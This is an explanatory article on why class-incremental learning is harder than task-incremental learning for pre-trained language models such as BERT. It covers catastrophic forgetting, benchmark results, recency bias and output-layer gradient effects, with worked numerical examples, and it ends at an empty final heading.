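# Why class-incremental learning is harder than task-incremental learning for pre-trained language models

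## What is the difference between the two settings?

A text classifier sorts text into a set of classes. The assistant in a banking app, for instance, has to classify a customer's message as being about a lost card or an account balance before it can help. Developers commonly build such classifiers on a pre-trained language model, a neural network such as BERT that has already learned about language from a large body of text. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of the classes they need.

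The classes rarely all arrive at once. The bank adds a product, or the assistant has to handle weather and alarms as well as money. The safe course is to retrain on all the data, old and new, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) notes that companies tend to do this despite the cost. But sometimes the old data are gone, for reasons that include limited storage and privacy law (Masana, Liu and colleagues, *Class-incremental learning*, 2020). Continual learning is the study of how a model can learn in stages, from data that change over time, and keep what it learned earlier.

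The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new tends to lose, quickly and drastically, what it learned before. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors on the new data, which moves them away from the values that suited the old data. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a small amount of new training can do serious damage. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the damage would be mild because the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on older knowledge, according to a 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues. The same network can learn both sets of data if training mixes them together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

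### Tasks, encoders and output layers

In most experiments in this field, a model learns classes in groups called *tasks*. It learns the classes in each task together in one training phase, after which their data are no longer freely available. The *task identity* is the label for the task a test input belongs to. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) uses "context" instead of "task" because "task" has other uses, but most papers on language models keep "task".

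The classifier has two parts. The *encoder* is the pre-trained language model, which turns a text into a vector of features (a list of numbers). The *output layer* is a single linear layer with one weight vector per class. The dot product of the features and a class's weight vector is that class's *logit*, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all the classes being considered. A class's probability therefore depends on which other classes are included in the sum.

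*Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) describes both settings using BERT. The base-sized model produces 768 features for each text. A first task of ten classes gets a linear layer with 768 inputs and ten outputs, and each later task gets another layer of the same shape. In task-incremental learning, the task identity is known at test time, so the model uses only the ten logits from that task's layer. Without the task identity, as in class-incremental learning, the model combines the logits from all the layers and chooses among every class learned so far. Together, the layers are equivalent to one large output layer, so both settings can use exactly the same weights.

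### The definitions

Task-incremental learning (TIL) uses only the logits of the input's task, which is known, while class-incremental learning (CIL) uses the logits of all tasks. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) formally defines both. Let X be the set of possible inputs, T the set of task identities, Y the set of all classes, and Y(k) the classes of task k. In both settings, the model learns tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, each from its own training data.

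- In TIL the goal is a function f: X × T → Y. It receives an input together with its task identity k and returns a class from Y(k).
- In CIL the goal is a function f: X → Y. It receives the input alone and returns a class from the whole of Y, and no two tasks share a class.

Kim and colleagues define TIL in a way that allows tasks to overlap. For example, one task could be to name the breed of a dog and another to name the kind of animal. The same picture would then have two right answers, and without the task identity there would be no way to tell which one the user wanted. A fair comparison of the two settings therefore has to use the same non-overlapping classes in both.

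Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) write X for the set of inputs, C for the set of contexts (tasks) and Y for the set of labels within a context. TIL is then a mapping from X × C to Y, and CIL is a mapping from X to C × Y, so the task is part of the input in TIL but part of the output in CIL. A CIL model usually maps the input straight to a class without identifying the task as a separate step, but it cannot get the class right while getting the task wrong. They also describe a third setting, domain-incremental learning, in which the classes stay the same and the kind of input changes, as when a model learns to recognise the same objects indoors and then outdoors.

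Van de Ven and Tolias introduced this three-way scheme in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) and treated it more fully in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019). Papers at the time were reporting very different results for the same method on the same data, and the 2019 paper traced much of the confusion to whether the task identity was available at test time. Others had already separated "multi-headed" networks, which have an output layer for each task, from "single-headed" ones, which share one. Van de Ven and Tolias objected that this distinction describes the network rather than the test, because a model with either kind of output layer can also use the task identity in its hidden layers.

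*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the same distinction between TIL and CIL. *Information-Theoretic Decoupled Prompt Tuning for Continual Learning* (2026) calls CIL the hardest of the three settings because it needs one decision boundary across all the classes.

### One network, two results

Suppose an assistant has learned two tasks. Task A contains the classes "card lost" and "balance", and task B contains "weather" and "alarm". A customer writes that their card has gone missing, and the network produces the four logits below. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

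| Class | Task | Logit | Probability in TIL | Probability in CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| card lost | A | 2.1 | 67% | 24% |
| balance | A | 1.4 | 33% | 12% |
| weather | B | 3.0 | not considered | 59% |
| alarm | B | 0.5 | not considered | 5% |

In TIL, the network is told that the message belongs to task A, so it compares only the logits 2.1 and 1.4 and correctly predicts "card lost". In CIL, it compares all four logits and wrongly predicts "weather", which has the highest logit at 3.0. The weights, features and logits are identical in the two cases. "Card lost" is also twice as probable as "balance" in both, so the network can still tell the two banking classes apart. The error comes entirely from comparing a class of task A with a class of task B.

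Any input that a trained network classifies correctly in CIL, it also classifies correctly in TIL. Suppose the input's true class y belongs to task k, and let z(c) be the logit of class c. Leaving ties aside, the CIL answer is correct only if z(y) is greater than z(c) for every other class c in Y. The classes of task k, Y(k), are a subset of Y, so z(y) is then also greater than z(c) for every other class c in Y(k), which is all that TIL requires. The network's TIL accuracy on any test set is therefore at least as high as its CIL accuracy. The gap between the two is exactly the share of inputs like the lost-card message, where the right class has the highest logit within its task but some class from another task has a higher one.

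This guarantee applies when the same fixed network is scored in both settings, but many published comparisons do not meet that condition. In van de Ven and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the TIL networks computed the softmax over the current task's classes during training, while the CIL networks computed it over all classes, so the two scores come from different sets of weights. Some methods also use the task identity to switch parts of the hidden layers on and off. In such comparisons, a TIL score below the CIL score would be surprising, but the argument above does not rule it out.

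### Chance levels

Part of the difference is the number of classes the model has to choose from. CLINC150, a widely used dataset for recognising what a user is asking for, has 150 classes, which Zheng and colleagues divide into 15 tasks of ten. In TIL, the model chooses among the ten classes of a single task, so random guessing is always right 10% of the time. In CIL, it chooses among all the classes seen so far, so chance accuracy falls to one in 10t after t tasks, or 0.67% after the last task. At that point, an accuracy of 30% is three times chance in TIL and 45 times chance in CIL.

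The same arithmetic affects the average score of a model that has completely forgotten its earlier tasks. Suppose a model is perfect on the latest of the 15 tasks but has forgotten the other 14. In TIL, it still guesses among the right ten classes, so it scores about 10% on each old task and averages 16% across all 15 tasks. In CIL, if it assigns every input to one of the ten newest classes, it scores zero on each old task and averages 6.7%.

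### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

The standard measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task, they test the model on all T tasks and record the results in a table, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the model has finished learning task i. *Average accuracy* is the mean of the table's last row:

ACC = [R(T, 1) + R(T, 2) + … + R(T, T)] / T

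*Backward transfer* measures how accuracy on each earlier task has changed since the model first learned it, averaged over all tasks but the last:

BWT = the mean of R(T, i) − R(i, i), for i from 1 to T − 1

Suppose a model learns three tasks and scores 95%, 94% and 96% on them, each measured just after it learns that task. After the third task, it scores 60%, 70% and 96%. Average accuracy is 75.3%, and backward transfer is the mean of −35 and −24, or −29.5 points. A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. Average accuracy alone can miss it, because a model that learns the second of two tasks perfectly but loses the first has the same average as one that keeps the first and never learns the second. Some papers also report *average incremental accuracy*, the mean of the average accuracies after each task. It is usually higher than the final average accuracy because it includes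 the early stages, when the model had little to forget.

Backward transfer is harder to interpret in CIL. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wrote their formulas for a model that receives a task descriptor with every input. In CIL, if the model chooses only among the classes learned so far, it has ten options for the first task's test inputs when that task ends and 150 at the end of the sequence. Accuracy on those inputs can fall because of the added classes, even if none of the old weights has changed. Negative backward transfer can therefore reflect both forgetting and a harder classification problem.

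*Sequential fine-tuning* trains the model on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting, and researchers usually treat its accuracy as the lower bound for a method's score. *Joint training* uses the data of all tasks at once and serves as the upper bound. Wu, Caccia and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on CLINC150 in *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning* and found that TIL and CIL accuracy differed by about 36 percentage points after sequential fine-tuning and by less than two after joint training. Choosing among 150 classes instead of ten therefore lowers accuracy only slightly on its own, and most of the gap arises when the model learns the classes in sequence.

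### The main families of methods

Continual learning methods fall roughly into three families, though many systems combine them. *Replay* mixes examples from old tasks into the training data for a new one. These examples may be real, kept in a small memory, or artificial, produced by a generative model.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty to the training objective. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Other versions penalise changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights.

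The remaining family of methods gives each task *its own parameters*, such as a separate part of the network or a small add-on module, and freezes them after training on that task. In TIL, this can eliminate forgetting. Another option is to train a separate network for each task, and van de Ven and colleagues argued in 2022 that this, rather than sequential fine-tuning, should be the minimum baseline for TIL. Most of the methods they tested performed worse than this baseline. The open problem in TIL is therefore more about sharing what is learned across tasks than about preventing forgetting.

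Methods that use separate parameters for each task normally need the task identity at test time to select the right ones. In *Rehearsal-Free Modular and Compositional Continual Learning for Language Models*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2024) built a system that runs in both settings but handles this selection differently in each. It keeps the language model frozen and trains a small module for each task. In TIL, it uses the task identity to pick the module. In CIL, it compares the input's features with a learned vector for each task and blends the modules by how well they match, so an input that resembles the wrong task gets a blend weighted towards the wrong modules.

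## How large is the gap when the same models are scored both ways?

In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested five pre-trained language models in both settings on three datasets. BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet each have roughly 110 to 125 million parameters. BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same architecture, but RoBERTa was trained on longer sequences. GPT-2 processes text from left to right and predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. XLNet also predicts one token at a time but can use the context on both sides. ALBERT is a version of BERT with only about 12 million parameters, because its layers all share the same weights.

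The datasets differ in how evenly their examples are spread across classes. CLINC150 has 100 examples of each of its 150 classes. MAVEN, a dataset for detecting events in text, has 47,921 examples across 163 classes, with hundreds of examples in some classes and as few as 15 in others. WebRED, a dataset for identifying the relation between two things in a sentence, has 31,441 examples across 243 classes and is more imbalanced than MAVEN. Wu and colleagues kept at most 1,000 examples of any class in MAVEN and WebRED, and randomly split each dataset into tasks of ten classes.

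Each model was given a linear classifier and trained in several ways. Sequential fine-tuning served as the lower reference point and joint training as the upper one. The other methods included elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and plain replay of stored examples. DER++ also replays stored examples, but penalizes changes in the model's logits on them. Hard Attention to the Task (HAT) learns a mask that reserves part of the network for each task. It needs the task identity to choose the mask, so it has no class-incremental score.

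These are BERT's average accuracies, in per cent, after the last task:

| Training method | CLINC150 CIL | CLINC150 TIL | MAVEN CIL | MAVEN TIL | WebRED CIL | WebRED TIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 15.09 | 51.22 | 7.62 | 31.24 | 4.21 | 15.75 |
| EWC | 12.11 | 41.71 | 6.85 | 24.18 | 4.02 | 21.00 |
| HAT | – | 34.56 | – | 33.53 | – | 21.11 |
| Replay | 82.13 | 92.00 | 57.06 | 39.74 | 36.11 | 59.86 |
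| DER++ | 86.29 | 94.71 | 50.38 | 66.40 | 29.42 | 47.47 |
| Joint training | 95.69 | 97.07 | 99.81 | 99.98 | 69.78 | 95.56 |

### What sequential fine-tuning leaves behind

In CIL, a model that correctly classifies only the examples from its last task scores 100% divided by the number of tasks, which is 6.7% on CLINC150, about 6% on MAVEN and about 4% on WebRED.

After sequential fine-tuning, most of the models score close to these figures. The five models score between 6.25% and 7.62% on MAVEN, and between 3.41% and 5.15% on WebRED, so knowledge of the last task could account for nearly all of their correct answers. The same is true of ALBERT on CLINC150, at 6.04%. BERT and RoBERTa do better there, at about 15%, but if BERT is perfect on the last CLINC150 task, it averages only 9% on the other 14.

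The TIL scores are much higher for some models. On the same assumption, BERT averages about 48% on the 14 older tasks in TIL, where guessing would give 10%. It can still tell many of the old classes apart within their own task, although Wu and colleagues' layer-by-layer probes also showed damage inside the encoder. In CIL, BERT rarely predicts the correct old class, because a class from another task has a higher logit.

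A wide gap under sequential fine-tuning can mean that a model has retained more of its earlier tasks. On CLINC150, a model that had retained only its last task would still have a gap of 9.3 points, because some random guesses on the earlier tasks are correct in TIL. ALBERT's gap is almost the same, at 9.2 points, while BERT's is 36.1. The extra 27 points reflect what BERT has retained about the earlier tasks but cannot use when all the classes are candidates.

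EWC, which gives the model no old examples to compare with the new ones, hardly helps. It raises or lowers CIL accuracy by less than four points for all five models on all three datasets.

### A larger choice or learning in sequence?

The gap after joint training comes only from having to choose among more classes. On CLINC150 this gap is small, at 1.4 points for BERT and at most 2.3 for any of the five models. The gap under replay is 9.9 points for BERT and between 8.8 and 15.4 across the models. Most of the replay gap on CLINC150 therefore comes from learning the classes in sequence.

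On WebRED, by contrast, BERT scores 25.8 points lower in CIL than in TIL even after joint training, slightly more than the 23.8-point gap under replay. The other models have gaps of 23 to 32 points after joint training and 24 to 28 under replay. Choosing among WebRED's 243 classes instead of ten is hard even for a model trained on all the data at once.

Learning in sequence does lower accuracy on WebRED, even though the gap between TIL and CIL doesn't reflect it. BERT with replay scores 34 points lower than with joint training in CIL and 36 points lower in TIL, and these losses nearly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Sequential fine-tuning has an even smaller gap on WebRED, 11.5 points, because its TIL accuracy is so low that its CIL accuracy can't fall much further below it.

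Dividing the CIL score by the TIL score avoids part of this problem. If both scores come from the same network, the ratio is the share of correct TIL answers that stay correct when the model must choose among all the classes. For BERT on CLINC150, the share is 99% after joint training and 89% with replay. On WebRED, it is 73% after joint training and 60% with replay. By this measure, learning the tasks in sequence increases confusion between them on both datasets, and WebRED has considerable confusion even after joint training.

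### The effect of class imbalance

Wu and colleagues observed that the models often did better on more evenly distributed data, and that imbalance hurt the continual learning methods much more than it hurt joint training. With replay, BERT's CIL accuracy falls from 82% on CLINC150 to 57% on MAVEN and 36% on WebRED. In CIL, DER++ beats plain replay on CLINC150 for all five models but does worse than plain replay on both imbalanced datasets, again for all five.

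But imbalance alone is not enough to create a gap. MAVEN's classes are very uneven, yet BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all score above 99% on it in both settings after joint training. For these three models, the joint gap on MAVEN is at most half a point, smaller than on the perfectly balanced CLINC150. The gap is 5.9 points for GPT-2 and 9.0 points for ALBERT, so it also depends on the model.

WebRED and MAVEN differ in more than how imbalanced they are. WebRED has 50% more classes, fewer than half as many examples per class on average, and a different kind of text problem, in which some classes may be close in meaning. Because the three datasets differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of imbalance. A cleaner experiment would use a single dataset, vary only the class sizes, and score the same networks in both settings.

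Imbalance can also inflate the TIL score. Wu and colleagues split each class in the same proportions between training, validation and test sets, so common classes dominate the test sets as well. If a task has one class with 1,000 examples and nine classes with 15 each, a model that always predicts the large class is right 88% of the time. Favouring large classes helps less in CIL, because the model must also choose between the large classes of different tasks. This could explain part of the gap on WebRED. Averaging accuracy over classes instead of tasks would help to show how much.

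### A score that breaks the rule

With replay on MAVEN, BERT scores 57.06% in class-incremental learning (CIL) and 39.74% in task-incremental learning (TIL). A single fixed network cannot produce both scores, because its TIL accuracy is never below its CIL accuracy. Of the 75 pairs of scores that Wu and colleagues report, this is the only one in which the TIL score is lower.

The two settings follow the approach of Buzzega and colleagues, who introduced DER++ in 2020. Their official code is Mammoth, a framework for continual learning experiments. Its documentation, AImageLab's *Evaluate*, describes one function that tests a model and returns both accuracies. To get the TIL score, the function sets the logits of all the other tasks to minus infinity, which removes their classes from the comparison. Under this procedure, the TIL score can't be lower than the CIL score, so either the two numbers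 for BERT come from different training runs or one of them is wrong.

A misprint seems more likely. The number 39.74 also appears as XLNet's TIL score with HAT on MAVEN. As BERT's TIL score with replay on MAVEN, it is well below those of the other four models, which range from 57.40% to 75.12%. Those four models all do better in this setting with plain replay than with DER++. BERT scores 66.40% with DER++, so its correct replay score would probably be higher than that. The other models' replay gaps on MAVEN are about 20 points, which is a better guide to the size of the gap than BERT's negative one.

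The remaining 74 pairs are all in the right order, as expected if Wu and colleagues scored each trained network twice. This does not prove that they did, because separate runs would usually give the same order. The differences in points are safer than the ratios above, which depend on each network having been scored twice.

### How the division into tasks changes the gap

The gap also depends on how researchers group the classes into tasks. Regrouping the classes for the same trained network doesn't change its CIL accuracy, because CIL ignores the groups. Splitting a task into smaller ones leaves fewer wrong classes to choose from in TIL, so TIL accuracy rises or stays the same. With one class per task, the task identity determines the class, so TIL accuracy is always 100%, even for an untrained network. If all the classes are in one task, the two settings are identical and the gap is zero.

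The gap also depends on which classes share a task. For example, a classifier might have four classes: "card lost", "card stolen", "weather today" and "weather tomorrow". It never confuses cards with weather, but it picks the right class within each pair only 70% of the time, so its CIL accuracy is 70%. If one task contains the two card classes and another the two weather classes, knowing the task does not help, and TIL accuracy is also 70%. If each task contains one card class and one weather class, knowing the task rules out the only class that the classifier confuses with the right one, and TIL accuracy is 100%. The gap is zero with the first grouping and 30 points with the second, even though the network and test inputs are the same.

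Wu and colleagues divided classes into tasks at random, which tends to separate similar classes. In a dataset of 243 classes with ten per task, a class has a less than 4% chance of sharing a task with the class most similar to it. This helps explain how a jointly trained model can have a gap of 26 points on WebRED without having forgotten anything.

When the tasks are clearly distinct, the gap can almost disappear. In *TASSO* (2026), models that link images with text learn a series of tasks, each a different image dataset, including aircraft, flowers, food and pets. Accuracy is only slightly lower without the task identity than with it. A model is unlikely to mistake a flower for an aircraft, so choosing among the classes from every task adds few errors.

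Longer sequences usually widen the gap if the number of classes per task stays the same, because the number of classes to choose from grows in CIL but not in TIL. In *PatchAdaNet* (2026), a study of unsupervised image classification, CIL accuracy on two 20-task sequences fell from roughly 50% after the first task to between 15% and 20% at the end, while TIL accuracy fluctuated between 45% and 65%.

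The division also changes the score of a model that has forgotten everything but its last task. With n classes in T equal tasks, such a model scores 1/T in CIL. In TIL it also guesses correctly on T/n of the inputs from each old task, which adds (T − 1)/n to its average. The gap is therefore (T − 1)/n. For 150 classes, the results are:

| Tasks | Classes per task | CIL | TIL | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
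| 5 | 30 | 20.0% | 22.7% | 2.7 |
| 15 | 10 | 6.7% | 16.0% | 9.3 |
| 30 | 5 | 3.3% | 22.7% | 19.3 |
| 75 | 2 | 1.3% | 50.7% | 49.3 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 100.0% | 99.3 |

The model forgets the same amount in every row. A TIL score of 50% means it has completely forgotten the old tasks when there are two classes per task, but has retained considerable knowledge of them when there are ten. Readers therefore need to know the number of classes per task to interpret a reported gap.

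Retraining the model under a different division into tasks changes which classes it sees together, as well as how it is scored. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a continual learning result depends on the data stream, where researchers divide it into tasks, and the learner. They tested the effect of the division in a small simulation, in which a "student" network learned to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network whose weights drifted along a fixed path. They divided the same path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, using 10,000 training examples in total each time.

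Dividing the path into finer tasks changed what the student retained. It made larger errors on parts of the path that were unlike the final task, but it preserved similar parts better, even when it had learned them much earlier. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern of errors along the path. The student predicted numbers, not classes, so the experiment has no CIL or TIL scores and does not directly measure the gap in language models. It does show that the division into tasks can affect learning as well as measurement.

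Korte and colleagues also predict that if a training method ignores task boundaries, moving them should leave accuracy unchanged but alter measures of forgetting, which compare accuracy before and after each boundary. The prediction about accuracy holds for CIL on a fixed set of classes but not for TIL, because the boundaries determine which answers are available at test time even if training ignored them.

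Their review of benchmarks suggests that these choices often vary without much notice. Studies of Split-CIFAR-100, a common 100-class image benchmark, use anything from 2 to 50 classes per task. The assignment of classes to tasks commonly changes from run to run, and the standard random split does not record how similar the classes within a task are. Korte and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Prabhu and colleagues in which continual prompt-tuning methods collapsed as the number of classes per task fell to one. This collapse could not show up in a TIL score, which is 100% by construction when each task has only one class.

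### What later studies add

In 2024, Wang and colleagues scored their modular system in both settings. On Web of Science, a collection of scientific documents split into seven tasks, it reached 90.6% in TIL and 79.2% in CIL. On a sequence of five text classification datasets, the gap was 5.3 points with BERT and 19.1 points with T5, a text-generating model given only a few training examples. The gap can therefore differ greatly between models on the same datasets, although the amount of training data also differed in this case.

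Wang and colleagues also tested the system on AfriSenti, a collection of posts in 12 African languages with sentiment labels. Accuracy was 56.8% with the task identity and 45.6% without it. They call the second score CIL for convenience, but every language uses the same labels, so the number of classes does not grow. The 11-point drop occurs only because, without the task identity, the system can pick the wrong language's module.

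*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports CIL results for more recent models on five task sequences. Kim, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which are small by current standards but up to ten times the size of BERT. These models generate the class name as text. The table gives the range of scores across the three models, next to the score of a model that handles only the last task.

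| Dataset | Tasks | Last task only | Sequential fine-tuning in CIL | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 15 | 6.7% | 4.7–6.6% | 96.3–97.3% |
| Banking77 (banking requests) | 7 | 14.3% | 7.6–12.7% | 93.4–96.3% |
| FewRel (relations) | 8 | 12.5% | 6.2–8.4% | 95.4–95.7% |
| TACRED (relations) | 8 | 12.5% | 11.3–12.2% | 98.3–99.0% |
| Topic3 (topics from three datasets) | 5 | 20.0% | 19.5–20.5% | 95.5–96.5% |

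None of the 15 sequential fine-tuning scores exceeds the last-task figure by more than about half a point. The highest scores are on Topic3, which has the fewest tasks. On this evidence, newer pre-training has not solved the problem Wu and colleagues measured in 2022.

The results are less stable than they appear in the table. Kim and colleagues also report a separate set of sequential fine-tuning runs on Llama and Qwen, in which all seven comparable scores are 10 to 42 points higher than in the main results. The scores on CLINC150, for example, are 47.6% and 45.5%. Sequential fine-tuning is evidently not a fixed lower bound, and a method's apparent improvement over it can depend heavily on which runs are used as the baseline.

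Replay scores also vary between studies. With one stored example per class, RoBERTa reached 66.7% in CIL on CLINC150 in Kim and colleagues' experiments and 83.0% in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Both studies used 15 tasks of ten classes. Differences in the replay memory or other training settings could explain the 16-point difference, which is larger than the replay gap between TIL and CIL for any model on CLINC150 in the 2022 results.

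The two studies disagree most about sequential fine-tuning in TIL. Kim and colleagues tested the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and found almost no loss of accuracy on old tasks. Wu and colleagues found that BERT scored 51% on CLINC150, compared with 97% after joint training. Wang and colleagues also found large losses on Web of Science, where full sequential fine-tuning of BERT reached 47% in TIL and training a separate module for each task reached 83%.

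Differences in how the output layer was trained may explain part of the disagreement. In TIL, Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task, so only that task's classes competed during training. Wu and colleagues may have trained one output layer with all the classes competing and removed the other tasks' classes only at test time, as the Mammoth code allows. Each new task could then also have disturbed the logits of the old classes. Learning rates may matter too. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times lower for the encoder than for the classifier, which would limit changes to the features. None of these studies varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

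If Kim and colleagues' TIL result is typical of careful training, the 36-point gap for BERT on CLINC150 is an underestimate. After sequential fine-tuning, TIL accuracy would be close to that of joint training and CIL accuracy would stay near the last-task figure, so the gap would be 80 points or more.

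## Why does a shared output layer stop predicting old classes?

After sequential fine-tuning, a model tends to assign nearly every test input to a class from its latest task. Researchers call this *recency bias*. Damage to the encoder can contribute to it, but the output layer alone can cause it because of how the usual training loss treats classes with no examples in the current data.

### How one example changes every class

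Let h be the feature vector of a training text, w(c) the weight vector of class c, z(c) = w(c) · h its logit and p(c) its softmax probability. If the right class is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p(y), which is small when the right class has a high probability. Its derivative with respect to z(c) is p(c) for every wrong class and p(y) − 1 for the right one. Because z(c) is a dot product with h, the derivative with respect to w(c) is the same number times h. Gradient descent with learning rate η therefore makes these changes:

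- w(y) changes by +η × (1 − p(y)) × h.
- w(c) changes by −η × p(c) × h, for every wrong class c.

In joint training, a class's logit falls a little whenever the model trains on an example of another class and rises when it trains on an example of that class, and these changes balance out. But the data for a new task contain no examples of the old classes, so the old classes' logits only fall. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) calls this gradient imbalance. Replay restores some of the increases, but a small memory holds far fewer examples of each old class than the new data hold of each new one. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (2022), a study of image classifiers, notes that the logits still strongly favour the newest classes even with replay.

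The changes also affect texts that the model is not training on. If class c is wrong for the training text, its logit for another text with features h′ changes by −η × p(c) × (h · h′). If the two feature vectors are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the logit does not change. If they point in similar directions, training on a weather request lowers the "card lost" logit of a message about a lost card.

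### Why new texts affect old ones

In language models, feature vectors often do point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, examined BERT, GPT-2 and an earlier model called ELMo, and found that their word vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. Zheng and colleagues found the same for the features that reach the output layer. They computed features for the CLINC150 training texts with two sizes of BERT and two of Pythia, and the features had high cosine similarity in all four. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 at right angles.)

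Not every language model has this cone shape throughout. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) found that the embeddings of the large Pythia models are spread evenly around the origin. This need not contradict the CLINC150 measurement. Zheng and colleagues put every text into the same prompt and took the features of its last word, which could give the features a common direction even in a model whose vectors are well spread overall. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that some earlier conclusions about the cone depended on unreliable measures, and that classification can benefit from an uneven spread. The relevant property for the output layer is whether the features of old and new texts have a positive dot product.

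### A worked example

Suppose an output layer has learned the classes "card lost" and "balance" and is now being trained on "weather" and "alarm". Every text has three features. The first is always 3 and represents the direction all texts share. The second is 1 for a lost-card message, −1 for a balance question, and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 for a weather request, −1 for an alarm request, and 0 otherwise. A lost-card message is therefore (3, 1, 0) and a weather request is (3, 0, 1). Their dot product is 9 and their cosine similarity is 0.9.

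The weight vectors start at (0, 1, 0) for "card lost", (0, −1, 0) for "balance" and zero for the two new classes. The learning rate is 0.1. The table follows the logits of one lost-card message while the model trains on three new texts. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Stage | card lost | balance | weather | alarm | CIL answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | card lost |
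| After a weather request | 0.775 | −1.225 | 0.675 | −0.225 | card lost |
| After an alarm request | 0.603 | −1.397 | 0.292 | 0.503 | card lost |
| After another weather request | 0.464 | −1.536 | 0.879 | 0.194 | weather |

On the first weather request, all four logits are zero, so each class has a probability of 0.25. Training on this request lowers the lost-card message's logits for the two old classes by 0.1 × 0.25 × 9 = 0.225 each and raises its "weather" logit by 0.1 × 0.75 × 9 = 0.675. After training on three new texts, the model classifies the lost-card message as "weather".

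The logit for "card lost" is still 2 above the logit for "balance", so when the model is given the task identity, it gives the right answer with the same confidence as before. If all of an old task's logits fall by the same amount, TIL predictions don't change, but a CIL prediction switches to a new class once the fall exceeds the gap between the correct old class's logit and the highest new-class logit.

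The two old logits fall equally here because the model gives both old classes the same probability on the new texts. In general, the difference between the logits of two old classes a and b changes by −η × (p(a) − p(b)) × (h · h′). On texts from a new class such as "card frozen", the model would at first give "card lost" a higher probability than "balance", so training would lower the "card lost" logit further. This can also reduce TIL accuracy, but an answer changes only once the correct class no longer has the highest logit in its task.

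The old logits in the example also fall more slowly at each step, by 0.225, then 0.172, then 0.139. The push on an old class is proportional to its probability, so it weakens as that probability falls. The logits of new classes can still rise. Liu and Huang (2023), in *Teamwork Is Not Always Good*, observed this pattern in BERT. They froze the encoder and trained only the output layer on event types from MAVEN, split into five tasks. On test examples from the first task, the correct class's logit fell a little and levelled off, while the highest logit among the newest classes rose with each task.

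These sizes hold for plain gradient descent. Many experiments, including those of Zheng and colleagues, use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight. The imbalance between gains and losses remains, but the steps are no longer proportional to p(c).

### Leaving the old classes out of the loss

One remedy is to compute the softmax over only the current task's classes. Old classes then have no term in the loss, so their weights don't change. This also stops the new classes' logits from rising as a group. Each update adds η × (1 − p(y)) × h to the right class's weights and subtracts the same total from the wrong classes' weights, because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p(y). When all of these classes belong to the current task, the changes cancel and the average of the task's logits stays the same for any text, whereas a softmax over all classes lets the new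 classes gain at the expense of the old.

Liu and Huang used a frozen BERT to compare the two losses on MAVEN, TACRED and Few-NERD, a dataset of named entity types. The scores are micro-averaged F1 percentages, which equal accuracy when every input gets exactly one label.

| How the output layer learns | MAVEN | Few-NERD | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss over all classes | 22.3 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Loss over all classes, old weights frozen | 26.8 | 17.6 | 22.7 |
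| Loss over current classes only | 68.5 | 61.7 | 49.2 |
| Current classes plus a fixed "Other" logit | 75.5 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Joint training | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.3 |

On MAVEN, learning in sequence scores 54 points lower than joint training, and leaving the old classes out of the loss function recovers 46 of those points. The features are the same throughout, so both the drop and the recovery happen entirely in the output layer.

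Freezing the old weights while keeping the old classes in the loss barely helps. The old logits can no longer fall, so training can reduce the loss on a new text only by raising the correct class's logit above them. Liu and Huang found that the new logits then grew even larger than in ordinary training.

In *Incremental Sequence Labeling*, Qiu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) multiply the downward push on the scores of old classes in entity recognition by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and a factor of 0 removes the push.

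In image classification, where researchers often train the network from scratch, the same change helps much less. Masana and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks. Leaving the old classes out raised final accuracy from 7.9% to 10.1% when the whole network kept learning, and from 5.3% to 14.4% when they froze everything but the output layer after the first task. An encoder that has learned from only ten classes gives the output layer features that are much less useful than BERT's.

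### Why separately trained scores are not comparable

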